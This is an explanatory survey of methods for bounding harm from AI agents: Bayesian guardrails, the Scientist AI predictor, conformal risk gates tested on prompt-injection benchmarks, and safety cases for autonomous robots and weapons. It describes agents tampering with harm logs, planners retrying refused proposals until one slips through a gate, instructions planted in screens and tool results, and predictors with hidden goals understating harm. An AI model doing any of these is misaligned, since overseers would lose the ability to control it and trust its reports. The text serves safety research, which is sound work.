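Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks add up over 25 steps. With α near 0, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rejected almost everything, even at high thresholds. With α near 1, it rejected little, and at the highest threshold the deaths came early enough to reduce the reward too. At values in between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse.

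This result is discouraging for the cautious bound. A guarantee with 95 percent confidence requires an α of about 0.00005, at which the agent can do hardly anything. The proposition gives no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so no theorem covered the more useful settings.

A separate test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. At large values of α, the bound held much more often than the proposition guarantees. However, for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the bound was usually too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, so a designer who looked only at it could miss failures on the more dangerous actions, which matter most.

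### Overcaution, computation and the meaning of harm

More data will not always correct an overcautious guardrail. Suppose that a theory matches the true one on every landing so far but predicts an injury on gravel. Only a landing on gravel could provide evidence against the theory, and the guardrail blocks that landing because of the theory's prediction. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. A human pilot could land on gravel and supply the missing evidence, but somebody would have to accept the risk without the guardrail's approval.

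Computation is another obstacle. The researchers could calculate the posteriors of 1,024 theories exactly, but nobody can do this for every plausible theory of a hospital's computers. They propose training a neural network in advance to estimate posteriors quickly. The guardrail must also search for the most cautious theory before each action. Deciding which theories to keep for a given α is much harder than estimating posteriors, because it requires ranking the theories and adding up the weight of those ranked above each one.

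They also prove a bound that avoids the ranking. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm by δ × P(τ*). For the patch, with equal priors and δ at 0.05, this gives 0.005/0.0167, or 0.3. With 1,024 equally likely theories at the start, the same product would give a bound above 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A complete theory of the evidence may be too large to work with. People often think about danger through partial stories of what could go wrong. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from such partial explanations but have not yet done so.

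Bengio argues that more computing power could make this kind of guardrail safer, because an estimate can approach the exact posterior without any new data. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, the danger grows as systems become more powerful. However, even the exact posterior is only as good as the data and priors behind it.

The meaning of harm is uncertain too. An instruction such as "do not disrupt patient care" has several readings, and having people label enough examples to settle them all would be impractical. Bengio and colleagues would make each reading part of a theory. A guardrail could then apply the most cautious plausible reading instead of relying on one that may be wrong.

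Both propositions assume exact posteriors, so neither accounts for errors by the network that estimates them. Such errors are especially serious if the agent proposing the actions can learn where the estimates are too low. If a network wrongly clears one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful proposals has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. An error rate measured on ordinary proposals is a poor guide to the error rate on proposals that an agent has selected because they pass.

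### Tampering with the record of harm

Data about past harm come from records, and an agent might interfere with the records instead of avoiding the harm. Two theories could agree about everything except whether the harm variable means an injury or an entry in the injury log. While the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio between their posteriors never changes. The guardrail therefore cannot learn from accurate data that the injury matters rather than the entry.

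If the log ever misses an injury, the data will favour the theory about the log over the theory about injuries, perhaps dramatically, and the guardrail would then be learning to prevent log entries. But if α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay on the list for as long as the log works. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided that the theory about injuries also treats tampering as harmful. This protection depends on the guardrail getting every decision right up to that point, because a successful attempt corrupts the evidence for later decisions.

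### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The network that estimates probabilities could itself be dangerous if it acquired goals during training, because it might then understate the harm of actions that served those goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI that is meant to prevent this. A predictor estimates posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. A separate program, called a scaffold, makes plans and proposes actions, and may use an untrusted agent to do so. The predictor acts as the scaffold's guardrail.

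The training data distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x". Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. The data record that the company made the statement on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe. During training, the predictor must consider "the product is safe" as one possible explanation of the statement, alongside others such as a wish to sell more. It can then estimate whether the product is safe instead of imitating what people say about it. The 2026 design specifies what converting data into this form must achieve, but does not include a finished algorithm for doing so.

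Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, though the predictor can still forecast them. If a delivery company rewarded a predictor partly for the number of parcels delivered, understating the danger of landings would improve its score. In Scientist AI, the score depends only on a fixed set of data and the priors, and developers may not choose between versions of the predictor based on how well things went after its answers were used. They may record those results as ordinary observations for a later training run.

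Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry, in which swapping futures that the priors treat as equivalent must leave the training process unchanged. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry cannot push the number towards +10 from every direction, because it would have to push equally towards −10. It could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The exact posterior satisfies the symmetry, but a partly trained predictor may not.

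### Comparing an action with abstention

The guardrail estimates the probability of harm if the system acts and again if it abstains. It expresses each as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and allows the action only if

log-odds(harm if it acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) < limit

A limit on the increase in the log-odds of harm does not cap the probability of harm. A limit of 0.7 allows an action that doubles the odds, since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. It would allow an increase from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10 percent to about 18 percent. A certificate of low harm would also need an absolute threshold on the probability.

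The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the safe choice. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this is sometimes wrong, as when a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, and that such cases need a separate analysis.

Another difference from the 2024 proposal is that the predictor estimates the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories. For the hospital patch, that probability is 0.0077, not 0.02 or 0.5. A designer can compensate with a stricter limit, but the most cautious plausible theory no longer decides.

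### What the Scientist AI theorem bounds

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" has a technical meaning here: over the whole deployment, with the guardrail in place, the predictor raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with always abstaining. At any stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by how far their answers are from the exact posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

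The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument is about whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harmful outcomes. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a mental-health chatbot might seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

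This number is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network often makes similar errors on similar questions. If one misunderstanding of the early signs of a crisis caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1 percent. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training score. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The paper leaves empirical validation to future work.

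The argument covers only harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, such as a gradual escape from human control. It does not apply to many harms to bystanders, such as when a drone injures someone in a yard because of one wrong estimate.

The theorem also does not cover misuse, questions designed to deceive the predictor, data selected to cause harm, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. It does not show that the total risk stays acceptable over a series of individually acceptable actions.

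The theorem's most important exclusion is honest error from missing data. The theorem defines danger by the exact posterior, not by what actually happens. Suppose that no record mentions the undocumented program on the hospital's server. The posterior probability of harm may then be very low, and an honest predictor will approve the patch. Even if the patch interrupts a service, the predictor is not dangerous in the theorem's sense.

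Lu and Bengio would have the predictor estimate whether such a patch would repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. They would combine those estimates with independent verification and checks of the system's current operating conditions. Inspecting the server might reveal the undocumented program, which more computation on the old records could not.

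## The view that the threshold should be calibrated on past cases

A hospital that has installed many patches on its server could use its records to judge the next one. It would need a score that ranks patches by risk and a record of which past patches caused harm. It could then allow patches up to the highest score at which the same rule would have let through very little harm in the past. The usual method, conformal risk control, assumes nothing about how harm arises, but it does assume exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the next one would have the same joint probability in any order.

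### From a score to a cut-off

Suppose the hospital has records of 199 patches, 12 of which interrupted a service. A program gave each patch a risk score between 0 and 1 before installation. For a cut-off τ, let Lᵢ(τ) be 1 if patch i caused harm and scored no higher than τ, so that the rule would have let it through. Otherwise Lᵢ(τ) is 0. The method chooses the largest τ for which

(1 + L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

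Here α is the threshold, unrelated to the α used to exclude theories in the previous section. If α is 0.02, the numerator can be at most 0.02 × 200 = 4, so the rule may let through three of the 12 harmful patches. If the four lowest scores among those 12 are 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.38, the cut-off goes just below 0.38.

The probability that the next patch passes and causes harm is then at most 0.02. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *G-CARB* by treating each of the 200 patches, old and new, as the new one in turn and computing a cut-off from the other 199. Each cut-off lets through at most three harmful patches from those 199, and so at most four from the full 200. It therefore can't be higher than the largest cut-off that lets through at most four harmful patches from the full set. Only those patches, at most four, can cause harm when treated as the new one. Under exchangeability,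 the real new patch is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the probability is at most 4/200.

The guarantee doesn't require the score to be a probability, or even a good guide to risk. It would still hold if the score were pure noise, but only about three patches in ten would pass.

The 1 in the top line sets a minimum number of cases. Even if no recorded case involved harm, the left-hand side would be 1/(n + 1), so an α of 0.01 needs at least 99 cases and an α of 0.0001 needs at least 9,999. With fewer cases, no cut-off satisfies the formula, and the system must stop everything. Letting through a single harmful case raises the second figure to 19,999. (Very rare harms demand large samples from other methods too, as a later section explains.)

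The bound is an average over cases, so it doesn't guarantee a low risk in any particular patch. A cut-off calibrated on the five yards from the first section could meet the threshold overall while the risk in the busy yard remained far above it. The bound is also an average over the sets of records that the hospital might have collected. An unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too high, and every decision would then carry extra risk until somebody recalibrated. Yu and colleagues warn that treating the bound as a guarantee for every run could encourage unsafe deployment.

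Finally, α limits harm as a share of all proposals, so if only half of the patches pass, up to 4 percent of those installed could cause harm.

### A risk budget for a phone agent

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) applied the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed action using the current screen and the user's goal. CORA executes actions that score below the cut-off and sends the rest to a second model, which recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or reconsidering. CORA also fixes the user's goal at the start and treats any text on the screen as untrusted, so that instructions in a pop-up cannot change the agent's task.

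The researchers wrote 150 harmful tasks covering 29 apps. In a third of them the user asks for something harmful, in a third the screen contains a planted instruction, and in a third the agent is liable to make a dangerous mistake. Privacy theft accounts for 54 percent of the first group, so many of the victims would be bystanders. Each step is labelled harmful or not based on the screen and the proposed action, not on what happened next. During the tests, the labelling was done by an automated judge that the researchers had checked against human labels.

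| Agent and safeguard | Harmful steps executed, as a share of all steps | Share of all steps executed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, no safeguard | 3.58% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM, prompted to check itself | 4.30% | 45.45% |
| AutoGLM, keyword filter | 24.37% | 47.47% |
| AutoGLM, second model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% |
| GPT-5 mini, no safeguard | 0.40% | 37.50% |

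With CORA, the agent executed far more steps than without it and did slightly more harm. The last column, which Feng and colleagues call "goal achievement", does not count finished tasks. On 20 harmless tasks from another benchmark, AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA, while GPT-5 mini completed 11.

The comparison needs some caution because the runs probably differed in more than the safeguard. A filter that can only block actions should not be able to increase harm almost sevenfold. The paper also reports that GPT-5 mini's harm rate was 0.34 percent among executed steps, lower than its rate among all steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

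The harmful tasks were deliberately drawn from a different source than the calibration records, so the conformal guarantee does not cover the 4.37 percent. In separate tests on 1,075 held-out cases with a budget of 5 percent, executed harm at the calibrated cut-off was 2.42 percent in most of these tests but 5.67 percent in the test of the second model. One result above 5 percent does not contradict a bound on an average, but a user who sets that budget should know that the actual figure can be higher.

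### Harm per step and harm per episode

CORA's budget applies to steps, and a low rate of harm per step can still mean a high probability of harm per episode (one complete run of a task). Suppose every episode has 20 steps, and one episode in five leaks private data at the last step. Then 1 percent of steps are harmful, so with enough records a limit of 2 percent per step would allow every episode to run to the end, including the 20 percent that leak data.

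Judging steps separately can also miss the harm, because each step may look harmless on its own. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation.

Their method, CARB, therefore treats a whole episode as one case. A ledger records whether any harm on a fixed list has happened so far. The researchers replay each recorded episode, stop it before the first action that scores above the cut-off, and count a loss of 1 if the ledger shows harm by that point. The formula for the patches then applies to episodes. Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, so actions within an episode can depend on one another in any way. In a variant called G-CARB, the scorer receives only the earlier records linked to the proposed action, such as the certificate and the note.

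They tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the results of tool calls can contain planted instructions. The data were 984 episodes from each of two language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, running without a gate. The ledger recorded harm when an agent carried out a planted instruction or sent a private marker to an outside recipient. This happened in 130 Qwen2.5 episodes and 221 Qwen3 episodes. The researchers randomly split the episodes into calibration and test halves 200 times.

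For Qwen2.5, a gate calibrated on steps with a 5 percent budget kept harm to 2.7 percent per step, but 13.3 percent of episodes were harmful, the same as with no gate. This gate also used only the current action, which may explain part of its failure to reduce harmful episodes. With the same budget per episode, G-CARB reduced harmful episodes to 3.5 percent.

A major drawback was that G-CARB stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 episodes and 99 percent of the Qwen3 ones. Giving the scorer the same number of randomly chosen earlier records worked about as well as giving it the linked ones. With random records, the system completed 16.8 percent of the Qwen2.5 tasks, compared with 43.6 percent without a gate.

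Linked records did help in 2,000 artificial episodes that mixed private and harmless work. A scorer with the full history stopped every episode, while G-CARB stopped only the 39 percent that contained a leak.

Better evidence matters because a gate cannot separate harmful episodes from harmless ones if its scorer rates them the same. If 20 percent of episodes would leak and the limit is 5 percent, such a gate can let through at most a quarter of the leaks, so it must also block at least three quarters of the harmless messages.

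### A bound with a confidence level

Conformal risk control gives no confidence level for the particular set of records in hand. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, obtain one from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean. Suppose a designer considers K cut-offs, fixed in advance. For each of them, let n be the number of recorded actions that pass and R̂ their average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss R satisfies

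R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

for all K cut-offs at once. The bound applies to the actions the system executes rather than to all proposals, so it is closer to what a certificate should state. The loss can be 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use a score for the severity of the consequences when an action fails, and 0 when it doesn't.

The extra confidence requires many more records. With 20 cut-offs, 95 percent confidence and no harm observed, a bound of 0.01 requires about 30,000 passing actions, and a bound of 0.0001 requires about 300 million. For harm that either happens or does not, the Clopper-Pearson limit from the first section would require only about 60,000 for the 0.0001 bound. The records must also be independent. Actions in the same run are not independent, so Zhang and colleagues take one random action from each run.

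In a simulated test of the bound, with 40,000 recorded runs and 90 percent confidence, the true loss stayed within the limit in all 20 repetitions. However, the square-root term was about 0.01, so the method could not certify any limit below 0.014, although the true loss at that limit was only 0.0035. With four times as many records, the lowest limit it could certify in every repetition fell to 0.009.

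CASEL is a rule for deciding how much checking an action gets. It multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the severity of the consequences, then chooses between running the action directly, verifying it, trying it in a sandbox, and asking a person to approve it. Its main experiment did not use the bound. In each of 20 repetitions, the simulator supplied the true outcomes for 6,000 test runs of 20 actions.

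Without safeguards, 32.8 percent of runs contained a failure with serious consequences. CASEL reduced this to 7.0 percent, while applying the same computing effort to the actions most likely to fail reduced it to 14.8 percent. The share of runs with no failed action rose from 29.5 percent without safeguards to 47.0 percent with CASEL. A simpler rule gave the strongest available check to the actions with the highest product of probability and severity. It reduced the share of runs with a serious failure slightly further, to 5.8 percent, but sent 12.6 percent of actions to a person, compared with 8.7 percent for CASEL.

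Adding a limit on the total expected harm of each run made the rate worse, raising it to 11.8 percent. Once a run had reached its limit, the rule used its checks on later actions that carried little risk. The risk estimates counted toward the limit were also too low for 54 percent of the steps that the system ran directly.

All these results depend on assumptions about how well the checks work. One assumption is that human approval removes 96 percent of failures. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of harmful runs rose to 21.0 percent.

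### Learning how the agent behaves

Recorded runs can also supply a model of the agent's behaviour. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) describe each state in a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and count how often each state follows another. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, which gives a probability of about 17 percent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

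ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a limit. A shield's calculation assumes the most cautious behaviour from then on, whereas ProbGuard's assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs.

With enough runs, the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For a self-driving system it takes 185 to 1,016 runs, with a weaker form of the guarantee. They recorded only 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not cover their results. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 would be a thousand times the drone's threshold. The guarantee also doesn't cover a chain whose states omit something important, such as whether the pot still has water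 in it.

The household results show what caution cost in completed tasks:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

In seven simulated driving scenarios, ProbGuard gave a warning before every collision or traffic violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and 0.01 seconds is too late to brake. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

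### Changed conditions and missing labels

A new version of an app, or a new kind of customer, can make the next case unlike the recorded ones. Feng and colleagues respond by weighting the records. If an app supplies 5 percent of the records but 20 percent of current use, each of its records gets a weight of 4. The largest weight then replaces the 1 in the formula. If the weights average 1 and the largest is 4, the minimum number of cases for an α of 0.01 rises from 99 to 396. Feng and colleagues do not claim that weighting always restores the original guarantee, and weighting cannot help with an app that is missing from the records.

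In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) watch for change during the run by updating a drift score and an alarm after each step. If the alarm goes off, the agent abstains, repeats its search for information, uses a safer tool or passes the case to a person.

A single action can also cause trouble by mixing harmless and dangerous material. Text from an outside source may influence the body of an email, for example, but it should never determine the recipient. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging over many harmless fields can hide a failure in a dangerous one. They give each kind of field its own cut-off and budget. In tests with six language models, this method kept to the separate budgets more consistently than the others they evaluated, including under gradual drift and attacks that adapted to the defence. The formal guarantee still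 requires exchangeability or fresh calibration, and each kind of field needs its own 99 cases for an α of 0.01.

No amount of recalibration accounts for harm that the labels miss. If α limits the labelled harm, then

P(harm) ≤ α + P(the system executes an action whose harm the labels miss)

The ledger in Yu and colleagues' tests detects private data by exact matching, so it may miss a leak in which the agent paraphrases the data. They acknowledge that nobody has independently audited the ledger's errors. The scorer can miss the same leaks. In one test on artificial episodes, when they hid both the exact text and the record of where the data came from and left the cut-off unchanged, the gate let every leak through. To estimate the last term of the inequality, somebody would have to investigate what happened after actions that both the score and the labels had treated as harmless.

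### Proposals selected because they pass

Repeated attempts can defeat a calibrated gate, just as they can defeat the Bayesian guardrail. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposals in the records is harmful, and that the gate wrongly passes 1 in 100 of the harmful ones. Harm then gets through on one proposal in 10,000, which meets the drone's threshold of 0.0001. If a planner makes 200 independent harmful proposals, the probability that at least one gets through is

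1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The gate is as accurate as before, but the proposals no longer resemble the recorded ones, so exchangeability fails. The proposal that finally passes would carry a certificate of 0.0001 even though it is harmful.

Even without intending harm, a planner that is rewarded for finished tasks may reword a refused proposal until one version passes. The gate might reject every version for the same reason, but if the planner finds a gap, it can use it again.

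Actions can also be selected after they pass the gate. Suppose that 10,000 actions pass and ten of them are harmful, all among 100 payments to new accounts. The rate of harm is 0.1 percent overall, but 10 percent if a later program executes only those payments. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply their bound to the actions that the complete system executes after applying all its other rules. This works for a fixed system, but a planner that learns from refusals changes which actions the system executes, so the old records no longer represent them.

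CARB prevents retries within an episode by stopping at the first refusal and handing control to a person or a sandbox. Yu and colleagues note that their replay of old episodes is valid only if the gate stays silent until that refusal. If the gate warns the agent or lets it try again, they need new recordings that include those interactions. CORA's advice to reconsider and ProbGuard's warnings are interactions of this kind. ProbGuard's warning names the rule at risk and the evidence for the prediction, which helps a cooperative agent correct itself but could also help another agent find a gap in the checks.

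Even a silent gate allows retries if the operator restarts the task after each stop. To account for these retries, the calibration would have to treat all attempts at a task as one case.

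## The view that the whole system should be certified before it is used

Treating all attempts at a task as one case is a step towards judging the whole system, and supporters of certification before use go further. They argue that the decision that matters is made well before any particular landing or delivery, when experts with time to examine everything approve the system for stated operating conditions (the places, weather, users and tasks the approval covers). A fairly simple monitor then has to keep the system within those conditions.

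### Meaningful human certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, makes this argument about weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Many opponents of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", but she objects that the phrase has no agreed meaning. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can abort. The person watching has only moments to decide, and people often make mistakes under such pressure. Cummings would have people make the judgement earlier, and calls her alternative "meaningful human certification".

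Her proposal has two layers. In the strategic layer, a decision maker, usually a senior one, certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so. In the design layer, rigorous tests must show that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. Only the design layer involves certifying a system, since the strategic layer is closer to certifying each action, although people may do this days or weeks in advance.

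Cummings argues that whether a weapon can be certified depends on how uncertain the engagement is. She says the Tomahawk missile already meets the standard for low-uncertainty targets, such as fixed, well-mapped buildings, because it can strike with metre precision from over 1,000 miles away using a digital map of the scene and no machine learning. In her view, the remaining mistakes come from people who pick the wrong target or enter the wrong location, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

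A target that is moving or has just appeared is a high-uncertainty target. In 1994, US fighter pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. People are bad at identifying such targets, but Cummings judged in 2019 that machines would be worse, because image-recognition software could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side. She would therefore keep people in control of these engagements for now, but she believes there would be an obligation to use a machine if one ever proved better.

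The burden of proof would fall on manufacturers and on the armed forces that buy their weapons, under international standards that do not yet exist. Cummings would also end the indemnity that protects US manufacturers when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield, which would give them a financial reason to test thoroughly.

Comparing a weapon's performance with that of people does not set a limit on harm to bystanders. If pilots misidentify 10 percent of targets in some type of mission, a weapon that misidentifies 5 percent halves the error rate but is still wrong one time in 20. Cummings also concedes that engineers do not know how to predict the errors of such systems in unforeseen conditions, so her standard currently rules out, in effect, certification for moving targets. For fixed targets, "low uncertainty" describes the building, but the people near it can change from one minute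 to the next, and an approval given days earlier cannot be based on who is there at the time of the attack.

### The safety case

In civilian engineering, approval often depends on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a test result, an analysis or a review can support each of them. Reviewers can challenge the evidence for any claim, or ask whether the narrower claims, even if all true, would establish the broader one.

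*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is a template for autonomous systems from the University of York. It sets out eight stages of work and the argument that each should support. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. This divides into a claim about operation within the stated conditions and another about operation outside them. To support the first, engineers must show that the design deals with every hazardous scenario they have identified, and argue separately that their list is complete.

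York first issued the guidance in July 2022. Version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, changes the names and descriptions of the documents that engineers produce at the last stage, verification, and updates the template for the verification argument. The other changes are few and minor.

SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so a threshold such as the drone's 0.0001 would have to come from elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. For example, automotive engineers decide on behalf of everyone else on the road whether a self-driving car is safe enough. SACE therefore requires a record of which risks each group is prepared to accept, though this record does not amount to a bystander's consent.

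### One hazard, from operating conditions to tests

Many of SACE's examples involve a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Suppose that a visitor's small child is standing in a corridor as the robot approaches. (The distances, speeds and tests here are illustrative.)

The engineers first describe the operating conditions. "Walls, doors and people" would be too coarse. The description must include materials, because some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. It should also list children separately from adults, because a collision that bruises an adult could break a child's bones. But with too much detail, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

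Next, the engineers identify the points at which the robot must make a decision. When something is in its path, it can continue at the same speed, slow down, steer around the object, or stop and wait. They consider each option twice, once assuming the robot has detected the object and once assuming it has not. This produces the hazardous scenario in which a child is standing in the robot's planned path and the robot maintains its speed and direction. They also list stopping as a hazard, because a stationary robot can obstruct a corridor.

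The safety requirement describes the behaviour of the whole robot: while it is moving, if a person is in its path, it shall stop at least 0.5 metres away. The engineers then divide this into requirements for the parts. If the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.4 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, then

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 metres

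The detector must therefore notice the child from at least 1.85 metres away.

Once the engineers have a design, they ask how it could fail. One method is to apply a list of prompt words to each component. For a detector, "less" means that it reports fewer objects than are present, which might lead someone to ask whether it would miss a child standing close behind an adult. If the detector is a laser scanner mounted too high to detect a small child, a second identical scanner at the same height will also miss the child, so a different type of sensor is more likely to help. The engineers can also add a monitor, independent of the parts it checks, that stops the robot if it breaks a defined limit. Hawkins and colleagues consider defining those limits correctly one of the biggest challenges in using monitors.

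The engineers then verify whether the robot meets the requirement. They might place child-sized dummies in corridors, simulate situations too rare or dangerous to stage, and prove that a detection always triggers the brakes. They must explain why the tests cover enough of the operating conditions, including unlikely events with serious consequences. Because a proof applies only to the model it is based on, Hawkins and colleagues would use formal proofs only alongside testing.

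### Leaving the operating conditions

Suppose the approval covers only dry floors, and a cleaner has just mopped the corridor. If the wet floor halves the robot's braking, the stopping distance rises to 2.1 metres, and the robot hits a child it detected 1.85 metres away. The safety case must therefore show that the robot can recognise when it has left its operating conditions and has a strategy for keeping the risk low when that happens.

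A system often cannot directly measure whether conditions are within an approved limit, so it relies on a substitute. In one of SACE's examples, a car treats the fastest setting of its automatic windscreen wipers as a sign of too much rain. The wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the approved limit, so the error is on the safe side. A drone approved for winds below 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts of up to 20, might similarly use a simpler limit of 12 kilometres per hour.

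The office robot could detect a wet floor from wheel slip, but its wheels may not slip until it brakes for the child. Handing control to a person would also be too slow. In experiments that Hawkins and colleagues cite, drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car. A better solution is to limit the robot to 1.1 metres per second everywhere, although deliveries then take longer. At that speed, its stopping distance on the wet floor is about 1.25 metres, so it can meet the requirement and the safety case no longer depends on recognising wet floors.

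Koopman and Widen stress that human operators used to enforce such limits, as when a pilot refuses to fly into a storm. An autonomous system has to enforce them itself, and it may have difficulty recognising a condition that nobody thought to include. In their example, the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, so a car may fail to recognise a construction worker as a person. A monitor for rain and speed would not detect this problem, because the car is still within its approved conditions.

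### Change after certification

The main objection to this view is that the system and its surroundings will change after the experts have certified it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that certification often assumes that the hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they will stay the same throughout the system's life. It is difficult to identify every hazard on a busy street, and a system that keeps learning can create new ones by changing its own behaviour.

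Experts could fail to find all the hazards in advance even if the world never changed. Koopman and Widen warn that there may be many different hazards on the road, each very rare. Suppose an office robot faces 1,000 kinds of hazard, and each occurs once in a million deliveries. A trial of 100,000 deliveries would reveal only about 95 of them. If the engineers fixed all 95, the robot would still meet a hazard about once every 1,100 deliveries, compared with once every 1,000 before the trial.

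UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, requires manufacturers to track safety indicators after release and use what they learn to reduce newly discovered risks. Koopman and Widen would remove the words "for a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A manufacturer would then have to show acceptable safety wherever the vehicle ends up, even if the vehicle's only safe response is to detect that it is beyond its limits and reduce the risk.

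*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the system check whether its own certification still applies. It would have a model of its own parts and a second model of the safety limits, taken from the safety case, and monitors would compare the two during operation. The system could keep operating after a change that does not affect safety. If a change does affect safety, the system would take steps to stop the problem getting worse, but it could not recertify itself, so people may have to recall and recertify it.

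In one example, a drone must report its status to the operator at least once a second. Its model of itself contains the rule that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor concludes that the drone cannot send and warns of a safety violation. This conclusion does not follow from the rule, because the damage might affect only reception. The drone's decision-making program then considers this possibility and may find that the drone can continue. If it finds no safe way to continue, the drone makes an emergency landing.

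The example shows how easily an imprecise rule could end a safe flight. A missing rule would be worse, because no monitor would raise an alarm. Fisher and colleagues expected to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents that software cannot easily turn into precise rules. They presented a framework for future work, without test results.

Recertification can reuse some of the earlier work. In SACE, every detailed requirement traces back to a broader one, so if the office robot gets a new detector, engineers can see which claims depended on the old detector. They would have to repeat the tests with child-sized dummies and check the reaction time, but could probably keep the evidence about the brakes. A new building could affect far more of the argument, and so could the permits that Bakirtzis and colleagues propose for specific combinations of use and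 context.

### Deeper review and the facts of the moment

Reviewers with months to work can change the design, as with the office robot's lower speed limit, whereas a check just before an action can only allow or block the proposed action. For a high-risk system, the reviewers may come from outside the designers' organisation, which makes them less likely to share the designers' assumptions.

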